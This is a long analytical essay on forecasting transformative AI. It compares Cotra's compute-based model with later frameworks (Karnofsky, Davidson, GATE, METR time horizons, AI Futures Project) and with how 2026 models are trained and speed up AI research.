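Specialisation may also shorten the horizon, since a program with one fixed job might never have to learn a new profession. Suppose a single transformative model needs the medium horizon and ten specialists need only the short one. At the growth rates in the first table, the single model's training run becomes affordable in about 2044. The specialists' runs become affordable in about 2030 if a different company pays for each, or about 2033 if one project pays for all ten.

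In the first of these cases, the specialists come 14 years earlier. The shorter horizon accounts for almost ten of those years and the division into ten models for fewer than five. The assumption of a shorter horizon seems plausible for customer service and much of programming, but less so for deciding which research to pursue, where the results may take months to appear. If even one essential specialist needs the medium horizon and people cannot do its job fast enough, most of the gain disappears.

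Epoch AI thinks a single model is arguably still a good proxy for when several systems together might have transformative effects. The arithmetic supports this view as long as the specialized systems have to learn most of what the single model would have, from equally slow feedback. A difference of a few years is small compared with the decades between the early and late parts of Cotra's curve.

### Routes without a brain-sized model

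The proxy is less reliable if the specialists are not pieces of a brain-sized model. Every calculation above divides up a model whose size Cotra derived from the brain. But a program that designs experiments or plans production might use ordinary software for most of its work and a small network for the rest. The network's size would then have no particular relation to the brain's, so there would be no reason to expect savings of only one or two powers of ten.

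Cotra rules out requirements below 10²³ FLOP because some company would already have trained a model that needed so little compute. This argument is also less convincing if the transformation could come from many specialised programs. A single company has much less reason to build a hundred programs for a hundred industries, since many of the benefits would go to others and each program might be worth little until the rest exist. The fact that no such transformation had happened by 2020 is therefore weaker evidence that it needed more compute.

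If no program in such a collection needed a larger training run than GPT-3's, all the training would have been affordable in 2020. The date would then depend on how long it takes to collect the data, write the remaining software, connect the programs and persuade people in each industry to use them. The formula doesn't convert any of these steps into FLOP or years.

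## What did later forecasts use instead of a single transformative model?

Most later forecasters replaced the transformative model with a list of tasks that AI must be able to do, and left open how many programs would do them. Their calculations changed less than what they were forecasting. Several still estimated the date from the compute in one large training run, and those who stopped comparing AI with the brain often measured one model at a time.

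### Automating science with any number of systems

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky set out to forecast AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He called it PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, a term that covered "either a single system or a collection of systems". He focused on science because innovation depends on a scarce supply of human minds. AI that can have new ideas could also find cheaper ways to run more AI, which would then have more ideas. He thought this could happen without AGI.

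Karnofsky described a single training process only to give readers an intuition, and he called it wildly impractical. In it, an AI plays a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement", with moves such as downloading papers and designing experiments, and a panel of people rates how much its work speeds up science.

Karnofsky found it more realistic that different AIs would learn different jobs, such as writing papers or criticising blueprints, from records of people doing them. Other AIs could learn to judge the results. For example, one might check papers for originality and another for errors, and a developer could use their judgments to train a third to write good papers. "Manager" AIs would then divide up the work. He expected each system to have its own customers and revenue, without anyone planning them all as one project. Eventually, some set of them would be able to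 do everything in research that used to require a person.

The ten specialised programs from the earlier example would meet this definition if they could do their jobs without people. But Karnofsky did not estimate how much compute such a collection would need. His dates still relied on Cotra's calculation for one model.

### Automating AI research first

In 2022, Cotra changed the target again. Her 2020 report had described something close to the virtual worker, but she was now inclined to think that automating most of machine learning research and engineering would be enough, if it made AI progress many times faster.

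In her simplified example, AI researchers need ten more years of work to train a model that can do science in general. If they suddenly get AI that speeds up their field tenfold, they can do that work in one year. AI that does AI research is then nearly as important a milestone as the AI scientist, because the AI scientist would follow soon after.

This lowers the training requirement in two ways. Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so the model can be smaller. The horizon can also be shorter, because the model may not have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. Cotra now expected that the first models to speed up AI research would be coding models that lacked this ability and worked on tasks close to those in their training data. Developers could train them on public code, companies' internal code and recordings of what engineers type. She also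 noted that code contains much of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind the result.

Cotra wrote about coding models in the plural and expected transformative AI to combine neural networks with other techniques, such as search. But she described the change as a smaller model and a shorter horizon, so her calculation was still based on a single model, but one that had to do less.

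Her median moved from about 2050 to about 2040, and her probability for 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. She listed her reasons for earlier dates roughly in order of importance and put the lower bar first, but she did not say how many of the ten years it accounted for. Further down the list, she expected commercial success to attract more research funding and early AI systems to speed up research. She also noted that deep learning had kept improving with scale.

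The last reason on the list is the easiest to convert into years. Cotra had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and correcting this moves the date almost four years earlier at the growth rates that apply around her original median. The other reasons would then account for about six years, net of the considerations that made her expect later dates. She ranked the lower bar above the price correction, so she presumably thought it moved the date at least as much, but the effects overlap too much to separate.

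One commenter doubted that automating AI research would speed it up so much, because researchers are often short of compute as well as labour. They pointed out that on two of the benchmarks where progress had surprised Cotra, developers had set the records by combining mostly familiar techniques with enormous compute. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments to run, automating everything else can at most double the pace. The lower bar therefore assumes, as the original definition did not, that AI which automates AI research will soon lead to AI that can transform the economy.

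### Davidson's gap between 20% and 100% of tasks

Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* replaces Cotra's single threshold with a gradual process. Davidson defines AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can readily do practically all cognitive tasks. Cognitive tasks include every part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. For a plumber, diagnosing a leak and deciding what to do next are cognitive tasks, but turning the wrench is not.

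He weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020, so AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks can do the tasks that earned 20% of the pay for cognitive work that year. AI can "readily" do a task if companies could profitably adapt their work to use it within a year. Like Cotra, he measures ability against the economy of 2020.

To automate a task everywhere, AI must be able to do it and have enough compute to do it at scale. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to write more than a billion equally useful ones to replace them all, which takes a lot of inference compute. Davidson did not expect the price of that compute to be a major obstacle. A chip that performed 10¹⁴ FLOP per second rented for about $1 an hour, so ten could match the estimated computation of a human brain for $10 an hour.

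The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) briefly describes how Davidson turned this into a date. He used Cotra's method to estimate the effective compute needed to train AGI, then estimated the gap between that amount and the effective compute at which AI can do 20% of the tasks. As developers cross the gap, AI takes over more of the work of improving software and chips. Effective compute then grows faster, which lets AI do still more tasks.

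As a simplified example, suppose AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP and the gap is a factor of 10,000. AI can then do 20% of the tasks at 10³² FLOP, and we assume each further tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points. Without help from AI, effective compute grows tenfold every two years, and better software accounts for half of that growth on a log scale. When AI automates some software research, the researchers move to the remaining tasks. With 20% of the work automated, they have 1.25 times as much time for each remaining task, so software improves 1.25 times as fast.

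| Effective compute (FLOP) | Tasks AI can do at the start | Speed of software research | Years to the next power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² to 10³³ | 20% | 1.25 times | 1.8 |
| 10³³ to 10³⁴ | 40% | 1.7 times | 1.5 |
| 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 60% | 2.5 times | 1.1 |
| 10³⁵ to 10³⁶ | 80% | 5 times | 0.7 |

Crossing the gap takes about five years instead of eight. The width of the gap also affects the date of AGI. The next table starts from 10³⁰ FLOP in each case and assumes that AI gives no help until it can do 20% of the tasks.

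| Gap | Years until AI can do 20% | Years from 20% to 100% | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 100 | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Factor of 10,000 | 4 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| Factor of a million | 0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| No help from AI at any point | Depends on the gap | Depends on the gap | 12 |

As Davidson points out, if the training requirement stays the same, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because earlier systems do less to speed up research. Cotra's 2020 calculation resembles the last row, since she extended the trends in algorithms and prices without including any effect of early AI systems on them. In this example, leaving out that effect makes the date between one and a half and four and a half years too late.

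Growth is slower in Davidson's full model than in the example because new ideas become harder to find and research also needs compute for experiments. With his original settings, the model forecast AGI in 2040. The faster growth rates measured since then move the forecast to around 2030.

The partial automation can come from one model or several. Ten programs that each do a different 2% of the tasks count the same as one program that does 20%, and Davidson notes that his framework most naturally implies many AIs. But the share of tasks still depends on a training requirement that he took from Cotra's method. If ten small specialised models could do all the tasks with much less training compute, his model would not account for this unless someone lowered the requirement by hand.

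The gap is also hard to measure. Davidson says his measures of AI capability should correspond to something real, but nobody can measure most of them directly today. He also reports economic growth, and thinks AI's effect on the world is probably a more important question than its abilities, but harder to forecast. In his model, even unlimited cognitive work raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay the same.

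### Adding an economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates economic growth directly, whereas Cotra's calculation uses growth only to define transformative AI. Each year, GATE's simulated economy invests in chips, data centres and research, which produces effective compute. This compute can go into training larger models or running more copies of existing ones. Training and inference compute together determine what share of tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for them. Their work raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more AI.

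*GATE* lets users choose how much compute full automation requires, and the share of automated tasks rises as the economy approaches that amount. It does not specify how many AI models there are. The AI Futures Project reports that *GATE* gives 2034 for AGI with its median settings.

The model also includes some reasons capable AI might not transform the economy quickly. Factories and data centres take time to build, slow tasks can hold back fast ones, and users can add a resource, such as land, that investment cannot increase. Users can also choose whether displaced workers move smoothly into other tasks or leave the workforce permanently. In Cotra's forecast, these questions arise only after somebody can afford to train the transformative model.

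But *GATE* requires many more assumptions. It has no separate limit on the supply of training data, and it treats better algorithms as an increase in effective compute. The list of tasks is fixed, so automation never creates new kinds of work. A benevolent planner decides how much to invest, and in the standard version the planner knows in advance how AI will develop. Epoch AI expects uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation, and *GATE* has an optional setting that accounts for uncertainty. These assumptions make *GATE* more useful for comparing scenarios than for forecasting a specific year.

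### Extrapolating the length of tasks

By 2025, AI systems could do enough useful work for forecasters to extrapolate their measured abilities instead of starting from the brain. The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time.

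According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, researchers have each model attempt each task about eight times, and fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from how long the task takes people. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the original result that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. The tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, and all involved software or research.

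Forecasters can turn the trend into a forecast by choosing a task length that seems important and extending the trend until it reaches that length. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) does this at 80% reliability. If the horizon doubles every 170 days, models will reach month-long tasks in about four years, when automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. Four years is between eight and nine doublings, which implies that the horizon starts at less than half an hour. The researcher had little confidence in extending the trend that far, since growth in compute might slow or horizons might start to grow faster.

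After joining METR, Cotra made forecasts using time horizons herself, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and she predicted that the longest would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 could already do nearly all the tasks in the test, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

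A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it from a 12-hour horizon takes 3.8 doublings. Those doublings take 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 27 months if it doubles every seven. Including both ends of the confidence interval widens the range to between five months and almost three years.

METR revised the tasks twice in 2026. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, mostly within the earlier margins of error. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) followed in November with a larger update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require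 judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of them useful. A forecaster who extends a trend in programming to all of AI research has to assume that this weakness will disappear about as quickly as the programming horizon grows.

The simple version of the method does not use compute, so it avoids Cotra's question of how much computation a brain-like model needs. But it still usually measures one model at a time. The model runs inside ordinary software that lets it use tools, and its horizon measures what the model and software can do together. If ten specialised models could finish a month-long project together, researchers could not tell this from their separate horizons and would have to test the whole group as one system.

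### From an automated coder to a superhuman researcher

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combined time horizons with a model of AI research. Its researchers argued in December 2025 that benchmark results had become better evidence than the brain about how much effective compute AGI needs. They forecast several milestones, which they define by what an AI company could do without people:

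- An automated coder is good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the original version, forecasters estimate the time horizon an automated coder would have and the effective compute needed to reach it. They account for AI speeding up research and for slower growth in investment. They also expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon.

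After coding, the model focuses on "research taste", or skill in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This partly answers the objection to Cotra's 2022 update. Once AI does all the coding, a company runs short of compute for experiments and more coding helps less and less, but the company can still speed up progress by choosing better experiments.

The dates have moved a lot, first later and then earlier. The group's April 2025 model put the median for a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. The December version moved full automation of coding three to five years later, mostly because the researchers changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland,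 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead.

By then they had doubts about time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, with the amount above 1 doubling every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

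The starting value was uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, but employees may overestimate the benefit. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a starting value of 1.2 gives a date in 2029, and a value of 4 gives autumn 2027.

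The researchers also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. When they used Kokotajlo's estimates as inputs, all three methods gave similar dates. He took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident, although he had chosen the inputs for all three himself.

The full model still includes compute and simulates the training run of the leading AI model. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues write that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught". They now use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to show progress, and assume that each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points.

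In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which they inferred that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in their most aggressive forecast three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

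When the researchers kept only the simulations that matched this estimate, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These forecasts depend heavily on one recent estimate for one company. METR's best guess was that overall progress there was about twice its historical pace, but it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The researchers had also not settled why their own model had been so far off. Their forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out some possible delays, as did Cotra's forecast of when a training run would be affordable.

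### How the forecasts compare

The dates in the table refer to different achievements, so the order of the dates does not show which forecaster was more optimistic.

| Forecast | What developers must build | Must it be one model? | How compute enters | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 report | A model whose copies could transform the economy of 2020 | Yes | One training run, with its size estimated from biology | About 2050 |
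| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI that automates science and technology | No | Through Cotra's calculation | About 2060 |
| Cotra, 2022 | AI that automates most AI research | In the calculation | As in 2020, with a smaller model and shorter horizon | About 2040 |
| Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, 2023 | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | No | A training requirement and a gap, with feedback into research | 2040 |
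| *GATE*, 2025 | AI that can do a growing share of tasks | No | Training and inference compute determine the share | 2034 |
| Redwood Research, 2025 | AI that can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability | In the measurement | Not directly | About 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | No, but the full model follows the leading AI model | Effective compute in the full model, but not in every extrapolation | 2027 |

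Karnofsky, Davidson and Epoch AI dropped the single model from their definitions but still used a training requirement like Cotra's to estimate dates. Davidson and Epoch AI can count the contribution of earlier, weaker systems, which Cotra could not. But they need to know how the share of automated tasks rises with compute, and there is much less evidence for this than for chip prices.

Uplift and revenue depend least on the number of models. If a company's engineers work three times as fast, the uplift is 3 whether they use one model or ten, and revenue includes customers' payments however many models they pay for. But forecasters could use these measures only once AI was already useful. In 2020, programs that completed lines of code were only slightly useful, so forecasters had hardly any trend to extend. Cotra could still produce a date because she based her estimate on the brain rather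 than on what existing AI could do.

The forecasts that focus on AI research also moved further from the definition of transformative AI. A superhuman AI researcher might soon produce AI that can do every other cognitive job, but companies would still have to build machines, run experiments and change how people work before the economy could grow ten times as fast. A transformative model is by definition capable enough to make that growth possible, but an automated researcher would first have to advance AI far enough.

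## Are the AI systems built since 2020 single models trained in single runs?

The most capable AI systems of late 2026 are mostly single models, as Cotra assumed, but developers train them in stages rather than in single runs, often with help from earlier models. The computation used in those stages poorly predicts what the finished model can do. These systems have begun to speed up AI research, but the world economy is growing far more slowly than the definition of transformative AI requires.

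### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the only difference between them is Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

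Before the release, the model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. This is close to Cotra's picture of one general model in many copies. Customers can use the same network for chemistry or code by giving it different instructions. As the earlier calculation for ten specialists suggests, one general model is probably cheaper to train than several models that share much of their learning.

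Some products do use a second model. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that the model's safeguards would send queries on some topics to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, in less than 5% of sessions on average. Opus 4.8 was meant to make the product safer, not more capable. Fable 5 could do just as much without it, whereas each of the ten programs in the earlier example did something the others could not.

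### How much does the surrounding software matter?

A trained model only turns inputs into outputs. Ordinary software selects what goes into each input, stores notes and runs the tools that the model calls. The ARC-AGI-3 test shows how much difference this software can make.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and people can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two ways of running GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The table gives the score and total cost at four levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much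 the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Every score in the table comes from the same trained model. The adapted software raises the score by 36 to 60 percentage points and lowers the cost. The gap remained with the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. It reached 100% in an adapted setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

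Cotra's formula gives the cost of training the model, and software like this takes hardly any training compute. So the same model could be transformative with one set of software but not another. If developers keep improving the software, a transformative model could arrive earlier than its training requirement suggests. But the adapted setup mainly keeps the model from losing its earlier work, which matters a lot in a long game, and it can't supply knowledge or skills the model never learned.

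A public competition on the same test gives some support to the case for specialised systems. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can run offline. This system, entered for one kind of puzzle, scored in the same range as a leading general model in its standard setup, though the scores are not strictly comparable because the conditions differed from those of the OpenAI tests. The result may not extend to most jobs in the economy, since few are as self-contained as these games.

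### Teams of copies and collections of models

A company can also run many copies of a model as a team. One copy might divide up a project, others do the parts, and another check the results. The copies all have the same parameters, and the company pays to train them only once, though from outside the team may look like the ten specialised programs. The copies differ only in their instructions, their tools and the input they have received so far.

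Adding copies of a model helps when a project has many parts that the model can already do, but not when the project needs a skill the model lacks. A copy that checks another's work is also likely to miss mistakes that come from their shared training. Separately trained models can compensate for each other's weaknesses, but each needs its own training run.

Cotra's calculation applies to a team of a thousand copies of one model, but not to a collection of even three different models.

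The Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which it describes as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The other routes are scaling up human-level AI, shifting to new kinds of AI, and AI that improves itself. Several could happen at once.

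This is consistent with Cotra's calculation, because the starting point, human-level AI, is about as capable as her virtual worker, and a collective could consist of copies of one model. But a group of different models, like the ten specialised programs, could also matter before any of them reached that level.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Developers now train a model in at least two stages. The first, pretraining, teaches it to predict text. Developers measure progress in this stage by the model's loss, which falls as its predictions improve. The second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, among other things (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage.

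oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives examples of how far the two can diverge. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
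| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss with its own code, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two had almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored below both o1 and o3, so a ranking based on pretraining alone would have been wrong.

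Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds the same change in the overall trend. The best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before. The faster growth began in April 2024, roughly when developers began to focus on reinforcement learning and on models that reason before they answer.

Pretraining gives a model feedback on every word, while reinforcement learning may give it feedback only at the end of a long attempt. The two stages therefore fit Cotra's idea of the effective horizon better than the idea of a single run.

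### Whose computation counts?

It is harder to say where a training run begins and ends when developers reuse earlier models. They can continue pretraining a finished model on more data instead of starting from random weights. They can also train a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), or train it on exercises and solutions written by earlier models.

Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with further training, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5. If these outsider's guesses are right, each later model builds on computation used to train an earlier one.

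Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining a model, 10²⁵ on continuing its pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. Some of the training text comes from a larger model, which took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and another 2 × 10²⁵ to write the text. The training total could then be any of these:

| What counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| The final stage only | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| All stages of the new model | 9 × 10²⁵ |
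| All stages, plus writing the text | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| All of this, plus training the larger model | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |

The last total is more than four times the second. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that difference moves the date by slightly more than a year.

The total that answers Cotra's question depends on what the larger model can do. If the larger model was already transformative, it was the first transformative model, and distillation only makes copies cheaper. If the new model overtakes it, perhaps because the developer kept only solutions that passed a test, the last row gives the right total, because somebody had to pay for both models. The larger model may also have earned back its cost from customers before the new one existed, so no project had to raise the whole amount at once. A second company that can learn from a rival's model needs to spend much less than the first.

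Distillation also makes it harder to say whether a system is one model or many. If ten specialist models generate the training data for one general model, the product is a single model, but the developer has trained eleven.

### Computation after training

GPT-6 Astra's scores depend on its reasoning effort as well as its training and software. In the standard setup, raising the effort from medium to maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7% without further training. The model also solved the games in fewer actions, so the total cost fell by almost half. Longer reasoning may cost more on other tasks.

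A training total leaves out this inference compute, so it can understate what a model can do. A developer might get the required ability from a model trained with less compute by letting it reason for longer, in which case Cotra's date would be too late.

But a model that needs an enormous amount of computation for every task might be too expensive to use widely. In the earlier example from the mid-2040s, the computers that trained a transformative model could run about 95 million copies of it. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computation to do its job well enough, the same computers could run only about 95,000. Training would cost the same, but there would be too few copies to transform the economy until somebody built far more computers.

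Falling prices would ease this problem. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed amount of AI work falls at least fourfold a year as hardware and algorithms improve. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Studies they cite find that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen even faster, by 5-fold to 13-fold a year.

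### What is 10²⁶ FLOP worth in 2020 terms?

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ FLOP. According to backslashN, a colleague of Kaplan's clarified that that figure includes reinforcement learning.

The figure surprised people outside the company. In March 2025, Willison (2025) had passed on a note in which Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms and thinks outsiders had overestimated the computation. He argues that regulators who look only at models above 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable ones. Since June,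 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

These models were trained with fewer FLOP than the largest runs Cotra expected. Under her assumptions, some project could afford about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and, at her growth rates, about 7 × 10²⁶ in 2026. But her anchors give the computation that *2020 algorithms* would need, so comparing the 2026 figure with them requires first multiplying it by six years of improvement in algorithms.

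Genewein and colleagues cite older studies that found gains of about threefold a year, and a 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that found about sixfold. The table applies these rates to 10²⁶ FLOP, along with Cotra's own assumption and MIRI's estimate for matching an existing level of performance. The last column shows when Cotra's trends would have made a run of that size affordable.

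| Yearly gain from algorithms | Gain over six years | Equivalent with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Year on Cotra's trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32-fold (Cotra, 2020) | 5 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2024 |
| Threefold | 729 | 7 × 10²⁸ | 2029 |
| Sixfold | 47,000 | 5 × 10³⁰ | 2034 |
| 20-fold (MIRI) | 64 million | 6 × 10³³ | 2042 |

The sixfold rate gives about half of Cotra's short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP. The threefold rate gives less than a hundredth of that median, though still more than her lifetime anchor. Developers would be about three years ahead of her trends at the threefold rate and eight years ahead at the sixfold rate.

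Even if the sixfold rate is right, the fact that AI has not yet transformed the economy is only weak evidence against her anchors. The short-horizon anchor has a weight of only 20%, and her curve gives a probability of 10% for 2031 and 15% for 2036. A run equivalent to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP therefore had a 10% to 15% chance of being enough.

The conversion is very sensitive to the assumed yearly rate and starting date. Doubling the rate from threefold to sixfold multiplies the result by 64, because the difference compounds over six years. Counting six and a half years instead of six multiplies the sixfold result by about 2.4.

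The 10²⁶ figure is also an upper limit for most Claude models, not a measurement of the strongest one. Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with Fable and Mythos having used more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP. At the sixfold rate, that would be equivalent to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, well above the short-horizon median. Some of the models, however, used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

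Another difficulty is that the fraction of computation new algorithms save depends on the scale of training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company had trained the 2026 model with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old algorithms could have matched it with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new ones would have been only 2.5 times as efficient.

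Compounded over six years, the first yearly gain comes to a factor of about 1,400 and the second to about 240. The first is closer to the figure needed for the conversion because it compares the old algorithms with the new model at full size. But compounding assumes that each improvement saves as much in later, larger runs as it did when researchers measured it, and some save more in larger runs.

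Nobody can check the answer directly, because that would require training a model with 2020 algorithms and around 10³⁰ FLOP. Such a model might run out of suitable data long before it used that much computation, since Cotra's central case requires about 2,000 times as many data points as GPT-3 had training tokens. Estimates based on test scores may also count gains from better training data as gains from better algorithms. Some of that data comes from larger models whose training compute is not included in the total.

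### How much AI research does AI do?

Forecasts based on the automation of AI research need a way to measure that automation. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the research AI performs. The company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

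If the 26% had taken no time and everything else had gone on as before, the work would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger if Claude also helped with the work that people led, or smaller if people had to spend a lot of time checking Claude's work.

METR staff tried to measure the pace of improvement by working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that Anthropic's capability scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

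Some of the difference between estimates comes from models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that newer internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

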